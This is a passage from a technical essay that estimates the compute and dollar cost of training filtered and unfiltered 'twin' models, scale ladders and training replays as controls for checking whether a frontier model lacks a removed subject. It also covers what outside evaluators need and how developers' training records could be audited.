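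Pretraining loss can't settle the question either. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says that models that predict text equally well tend to have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities can't be predicted in advance. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. The correspondence should also fail between a model and a twin trained on a filtered corpus, because removing 1% of the corpus can leave the overall loss almost unchanged while the filtered twin lacks a whole subject.

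A more direct approach is to watch for the internal parts that an ability depends on. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, tracked when models formed an attention head that looks at the previous token, which they need before they can continue repeated patterns. Across 30 small models, the timing of this head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained the ability, and the head typically formed about 15% of training before the ability appeared. In a test where the head was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not acquire the ability, but adding a further condition removed the false alarms. The method needs a known precursor, and Howe gives none for the recall of a particular subject.

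Small training runs also can't establish how far their results extend to larger models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) concludes that researchers have to verify predictions across model sizes with experiments at a larger scale. If models learn a fact only above a certain size, that means training at least one model above that size on the data containing the fact.

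## What such controls would cost for a frontier model

The budget limits the size of the proxy, which largely determines how far an evaluator has to extrapolate. Any cost estimate has to start from a target training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

That estimate dates from 2025, but Epoch still gives it on a summary page that also lists survey data from July 2026. Newer runs are probably larger. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put a run one year after Grok 4 at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The calculations here use 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the target were five times larger, the dollar amounts would rise fivefold and the percentages would stay the same.

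### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second, and the cost estimate uses 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for Nvidia's H800. Utilization is the share of that speed that goes into training the model. The estimate assumes utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining, the main training run on text, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

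At the geometric midpoint of each range (23% and $2.12), the target run would take 613 million chip-hours and cost $1.3 billion. The cost would be $0.6 billion under the cheapest assumptions and $2.8 billion under the most expensive.

O'Brien and colleagues' twins provide a check on the assumed utilization. Each took 15,632 chip-hours for 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 41% utilization, which is above the top of the assumed range. At that rate, the target run would cost about $730 million. However, the twins' training used only 128 chips, and high utilization may be harder to sustain on a much larger cluster.

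An outside evaluator may also pay far more per chip-hour than a developer with a long contract. One 2025 estimate, discussed below, used Amazon's on-demand price of $12.29 per chip-hour.

### Twins at a fraction of the target's size

Every figure in this table is arithmetic. The sizes assume compute-optimal training, except in the first row, and the costs use the middle assumptions.

| Share of target run | Operations | Parameters | Training tokens | Cost of one run |
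|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (repeat of a 6.9B twin) | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.9 billion | 0.55 trillion | $60,000 |
| 0.01% | 5 × 10²² | 20 billion | 0.41 trillion | $130,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 × 10²³ | 65 billion | 1.3 trillion | $1.3 million |
| 1% | 5 × 10²⁴ | 204 billion | 4.1 trillion | $13 million |
| 10% | 5 × 10²⁵ | 645 billion | 12.9 trillion | $130 million |
| 100% | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | $1.3 billion |

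A scale ladder with one model at each of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the target run's compute would use 1.11% of that compute in total. Training filtered and unfiltered versions of each model, with three seeds per version, raises this to 18 runs and 6.7% of the target's compute, or about $87 million. Even the ladder's smallest models would be larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter twins.

The six largest runs account for 90% of that cost. Training one pair at the largest size instead of three would cut the total to 2.7%, or $35 million. The researchers would then have to estimate the variation between seeds from smaller models, which is risky if the largest models are close to a threshold where some seeds learn the material and others don't. Six additional runs each at 2 billion and 6.5 billion parameters would add less than 0.01% of the target's compute.

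Filtering also takes little compute at this scale, because the compute needed to classify a token doesn't grow with the size of the model trained on it. If the total compute for O'Brien and colleagues' filter rose in proportion to the corpus, filtering 4.1 trillion tokens would take about 0.04% of the compute for one 204-billion-parameter run. Measuring how much compute a filtered model needs to match its unfiltered twin would add to this. The largest protein model needed up to 1/240 of its pretraining compute, so a similar test on a 204-billion-parameter model might cost around $54,000.

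Testing several subjects doesn't require a full ladder for each, because all the filtered models can share one set of unfiltered twins. For five subjects, this would take about 20% of the target's compute, instead of 33% for five separate ladders. Removable modules could replace the five filtered models with one, bringing the compute back down to about 6.7%, but only if the modules isolate each subject as well at 204 billion parameters as they did in much smaller models.

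### The distance left to extrapolate

The target run is about 22,000 times larger than one of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs. The ladder would reduce that gap to a factor of 100, but its models span only a hundredfold range of compute. An evaluator would therefore have to extrapolate the trend another hundredfold beyond the largest models.

Khaddaj and colleagues' proxies used 1/175 of the compute of the models whose losses they tracked. At that ratio, a proxy for the target would need about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a compute-optimal model with 154 billion parameters. Three pairs of these proxies would take 3.4% of the target's compute, or $45 million. If the 85-fold ratio in the paper's appendix is the right one, the share rises to 7.1%. The largest models in that study had 760 million parameters, so either ratio may be unsafe at the target's size.

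A hundredfold difference in compute also means a tenfold difference in parameters. If Gu and colleagues' measurements hold for models this large, even the 204-billion-parameter proxy could miss rare facts that the target is large enough to learn.

The compute ratio may also understate how far a proxy is behind a frontier model, because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same compute. Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models on text held out from training in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The losses alone can't show how much of this acceleration came from larger training runs. But a proxy trained with an older public recipe could be much further behind a 2026 model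 than its compute suggests.

A shared test of loss would let an evaluator measure part of that gap directly. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft has already run one of its models on OpenAI's held-out text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with the same access could measure each proxy's loss on that text. However, the text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the result would be a weak measure of how much biology a model knows.

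### Restarting the target itself

A restart at full size avoids extrapolating across model sizes. If a fraction f of training remains when the target data first appear, k replays, counting both altered and unaltered ones, take f × k times as much compute as the original run.

The finished target model can serve as one unaltered replay, but only if the evaluator chooses the test questions without looking at its answers.

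The next table compares complete experiments. Again, all the figures are arithmetic.

| Experiment | Runs | Share of target run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of 6.9B twins | 2 | 0.01% | $120,000 |
| Three pairs at 154 billion parameters | 6 | 3.4% | $45 million |
| Scale ladder from 20 to 204 billion parameters | 18 | 6.7% | $87 million |
| Replays of the last 1% of training | 6 | 6% | $78 million |
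| Replays of the last tenth | 6 | 60% | $780 million |
| Never-exposed model at full size | 1 | 100% | $1.3 billion |

Six replays therefore take less compute than the ladder only if the data arrive in about the last 1.1% of training. A developer could use less compute by comparing one altered replay with the finished model. For data that arrive in the last tenth of training, this takes 10% of the original compute, as much as training one 645-billion-parameter proxy. The replay is probably the better choice because it tests the actual target, but a single run of each kind could detect only a large effect.

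### Sparse models

The parameter counts in the first table are for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In a sparse model, each layer contains many experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. Unlike the experts in the DEMix experiments, these needn't correspond to subjects. Training compute depends on the parameters that process each token, called active parameters, so the rule of thumb becomes 6 × (active parameters) × tokens.

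A sparse proxy with 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of which are active for any token, could train on 8.3 trillion tokens with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The dense model with the same compute has 204 billion parameters and trains on 4.1 trillion tokens. The sparse model has five times as many parameters in total but half as many active ones, so it isn't obvious which proxy is larger.

Whether the proxy is dense or sparse matters for absent knowledge because a sparse model might store facts in experts that most tokens never use. If so, its capacity for facts would depend more on total parameters than on active ones, and a dense proxy would learn fewer rare facts than a sparse one trained with the same compute. The safest design gives the proxy the same proportion of active parameters as the target. The evaluator would also need to re-estimate the best number of tokens per parameter, since the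 figure of 20 comes from dense models.

Sparsity makes checkpoints larger too. At 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of the sparse proxy takes up 12 terabytes, compared with 2.4 for the dense one.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model has to write each answer one token at a time, which often leaves chips idle.

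Denain and Wu therefore assume lower utilization for this stage, 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. They count both stages as training compute, so Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 presumably includes both.

If reinforcement learning accounts for half of the target's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, pretraining would cost about $650 million at the middle assumptions. Reinforcement learning would cost $1.5 billion with the utilization range in the main text, or $4.7 billion with the range in the appendix. Repeating pretraining alone would therefore take half of the operations but only 12% to 30% of the money.

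Comparing models before any reinforcement learning would be cheaper. A ladder based only on the pretraining half would cost about $43 million. This comparison is enough to find out what a model learned from the text, and nearly all the twin experiments compared models at this stage. But it can't show how much better the finished model would be at using that knowledge.

Each twin would have to go through reinforcement learning itself. The filtered twin couldn't train on answers written by the target model, because those answers could contain the knowledge that the filter removed. A difference between large twins also might not appear in small proxies, because a model that never solves a problem gets the same low score on every attempt and has nothing to learn from.

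Restarts also take much more compute. If the target data first appear in the last tenth of pretraining, the developer must repeat that tenth and then all the reinforcement learning. If compute is split equally between the two stages, each restart takes 55% of the original operations, compared with 10% if the model had only been pretrained.

### What developers spend on experiments

Roland and colleagues say that training a separate filtered model for every set of permitted capabilities is prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. That is a reasonable objection to serving such models as products, but a control needs much less compute, and developers already spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

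Denain and Wu estimated the share that went to final runs at three companies. The last column applies the ladder's 6.7% to each company's final runs, treating them as a single target.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Ladder's share of R&D compute spending (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 1.5% |
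| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.8% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without it, the company's share falls to about 12%.

These figures measure spending, which isn't proportional to operations. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. A ladder of well-planned pretraining runs might be more efficient than the average experiment.

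By this measure, even a second full training run looks more feasible than developers and researchers usually assume. For a single model, it would have taken less than 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, because that figure covers several models. A company could run one such control for an important question, but not one for every subject or every release.

More recent figures give a similar result. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The $87 million ladder would be about 1.5% of that $5.93 billion, or 3.2% under the most expensive assumptions. Anthropic doesn't divide the total between final runs and experiments, and its own largest run may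 not resemble the 5 × 10²⁶ target.

The time required is also short for a large developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users that year. Half of that capacity could supply the ladder's 41 million chip-hours in about two days and the full target run's chip-hours in about 29 days.

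Developers may already have part of the ladder. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of OpenAI's final runs excluded "derisking runs", the experimental runs that prepare for them. If a developer's derisking runs used the unfiltered corpus, suitable model sizes and repeatable settings, it would need to train only the filtered twins, which would roughly halve the cost.

Computing capacity is also a constraint. In its filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that customer demand consistently exceeds the available compute. The two days of computing for a control would therefore take chips away from customers or other research.

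### What an outside evaluator would need

Under the middle assumptions, an outside group with $1 million could train three pairs of compute-optimal models with about 23 billion parameters each, or one pair with about 40 billion each. At Amazon's on-demand price, the same money would train three pairs with fewer than 10 billion each. The group could repeat the existing experiments at a somewhat larger size but could not pay for the ladder.

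Compute is only part of what it would need. The developer would also have to provide information that few companies publish:

- **An index of the training data.** The evaluator has to find every document about the subject, including paraphrases and translations. For the dense target in the first table, the corpus would hold about 41 trillion tokens, or roughly 160 terabytes.
- **The order of the data.** This shows when the model first met the subject and lets a replay use the same batches. It takes little storage if the developer has kept the random seeds and the code that loaded the data.
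- **Checkpoints with optimizer state.** Each would take up about 24 terabytes for the dense target. Just holding one in memory would take more than 300 H100 chips, so a replay would have to run on the developer's machines or on a similar cluster.
- **Filter labels.** The evaluator needs to know which documents the filter removed and the scores behind those decisions, along with a sample of the documents it kept, to estimate how many it missed.

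A ladder requires the data and the labels but no checkpoints. An evaluator could avoid needing either by using a public corpus, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but the result would then apply to that corpus rather than the developer's. A subject rare in public web text might be common in a developer's licensed books or synthetic documents.

Restarting training requires everything on the list. No one could replay training from a model's weights alone or by querying the finished product.

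It would probably be most practical for the developer to run an experiment that the evaluator designs. The evaluator would choose the subject and the number of seeds, inspect the filter's mistakes, and keep the test questions secret until the models had finished training. The corpus and checkpoints could then stay inside the company.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary of the company's October 2026 filing, reports that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, while other steps to slow the pace of development depend on the whole industry. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to design and supervise a twin experiment, but they would need more than a right to test a finished model. Any commitment or law meant to make retraining controls possible would also have to cover training data, old checkpoints and a share of the developer's compute.

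Pachocki's proposal that developers report loss as a shared measure would require much less, since a developer can calculate loss from one finished base model. Loss could help an evaluator check that the twins predict unrelated text equally well, but a developer would still have to train the filtered twin.

### Checking the developer's training records

If the developer trains the twins, the evaluator needs evidence that the filtered model was trained only on filtered data. The basic check is to recompute part of the developer's training log, as in Thudi and colleagues' audit.

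The audit should begin with the initial weights. Otherwise, a developer could start the "filtered" model from a checkpoint already trained on the subject, and every later step would still pass the audit. To prevent this, the auditor can choose the random seed and generate the initial weights independently. Before training, the developer can also give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the filtered corpus, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor can later use it to confirm that the corpus searched for leaks is the same one listed in the training log.

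Recomputing a whole run would double its cost, but a random sample is much cheaper. Suppose the developer saves enough checkpoints to divide a run into 10,000 equal segments and falsifies a fraction q of them. An auditor who recomputes m random segments finds at least one false segment with a probability of about

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one. That takes 3% of the run's compute, or about $390,000 for a 204-billion-parameter model. But if the developer has hidden the forbidden documents in just 10 segments, the same audit has only a 26% chance of finding one of them. Ten segments of that run would hold about 4 billion tokens, more than enough to cover a specialized subject.

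Storage limits this method. Ten thousand checkpoints of the 204-billion-parameter model would take up about 24,000 terabytes. The developer could save fewer checkpoints, but each segment would then be longer, and checking the same number of segments would take a larger share of the run's compute. The developer could also recreate missing checkpoints by replaying training from earlier ones, if training is exactly repeatable.

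Exact repetition would also let the auditor reject any mismatch, closing the gap that Thudi and colleagues used to hide false records.

For a ladder, the auditor can do a simpler check at the bottom by training one of the 20-billion-parameter pairs independently, for about $260,000, and comparing the results with the developer's. Small differences would be normal, but a very different gap on the forget domain would be a reason to examine the larger runs more closely. Matching results would not prove that the developer trained the larger models honestly.

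None of these checks would reveal relevant documents left in the filtered corpus, like the near-copies in Bordt and Pawelczyk's run.

### The proposal for small "analog" models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a different kind of access, in which any laboratory that releases a frontier model would have to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, a similar architecture and the same training data. Its later training would use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog and apply them to the frontier model.

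An analog with 8 billion parameters would cost an estimated $92,759. Training it from scratch accounts for $70,053 of that, or 5,700 chip-hours. Distillation costs $12,290, safety training $8,603, and three years of hosting $1,813.

The estimate seems too low for a model trained on a frontier developer's whole corpus. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, 5,700 chip-hours would let a dense 8-billion-parameter model train on about 170 billion tokens. That is roughly compute-optimal for the analog, but less than half a percent of the 41 trillion tokens in the first table. A sample that small could leave out rare subjects altogether. A sparse analog could train on more text in the same number of chip-hours, but probably still far less than the full corpus.

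An analog made this way can't serve as a control that was never exposed to the forget domain, because it trains on the same kind of data as the frontier model, including any text on that domain. At best, it could serve as the unfiltered model in a pair, alongside one trained on filtered data.

Filtering the analog's own corpus wouldn't be enough either, because distillation can pass on knowledge from the frontier model. If the analog trains on the frontier model's answers to virology questions, it has been trained on virology even though its corpus contained no virology papers. Upadhyay and colleagues rely on this property, citing research on distillation as evidence that small models can carry the "core knowledge and capabilities" of larger ones. Leaving virology questions out of the distillation data would reduce the problem, but the frontier model's answers about medicine or farming could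 still include relevant facts.

Upadhyay and colleagues' evidence for using small models also concerns behaviour rather than factual knowledge. In one experiment they cite, researchers found a change to the activations of small models that controlled some aspect of behaviour, such as refusing requests, and translated it into a form that worked in models with up to 8 billion parameters. This suggests that models of different sizes represent some behaviours in similar ways, but it doesn't show that a small model lacks the same facts as a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues also argue that capabilities grow smoothly with size, although they accept that some behaviours may appear only in frontier models. Knowledge of the biographies in Gu and colleagues' work, for example, clearly doesn't grow smoothly.

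A modest change would make the proposal useful for studying absent knowledge. The laboratory could train two small models from scratch, both without distillation, and release them. One model's training data would include the forget domain and the other's would exclude it. Training the pair would cost about $140,000 at the paper's prices. Publishing the filter's labels and the order of the data would let other researchers repeat the comparison with more seeds.

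The pair would give outsiders a control trained on the developer's own data mixture, which no public corpus can provide. But each model would use only about 1/60,000 of the frontier model's compute, so the pair could show what an 8-billion-parameter model learned from the data without settling what the frontier model learned from them.
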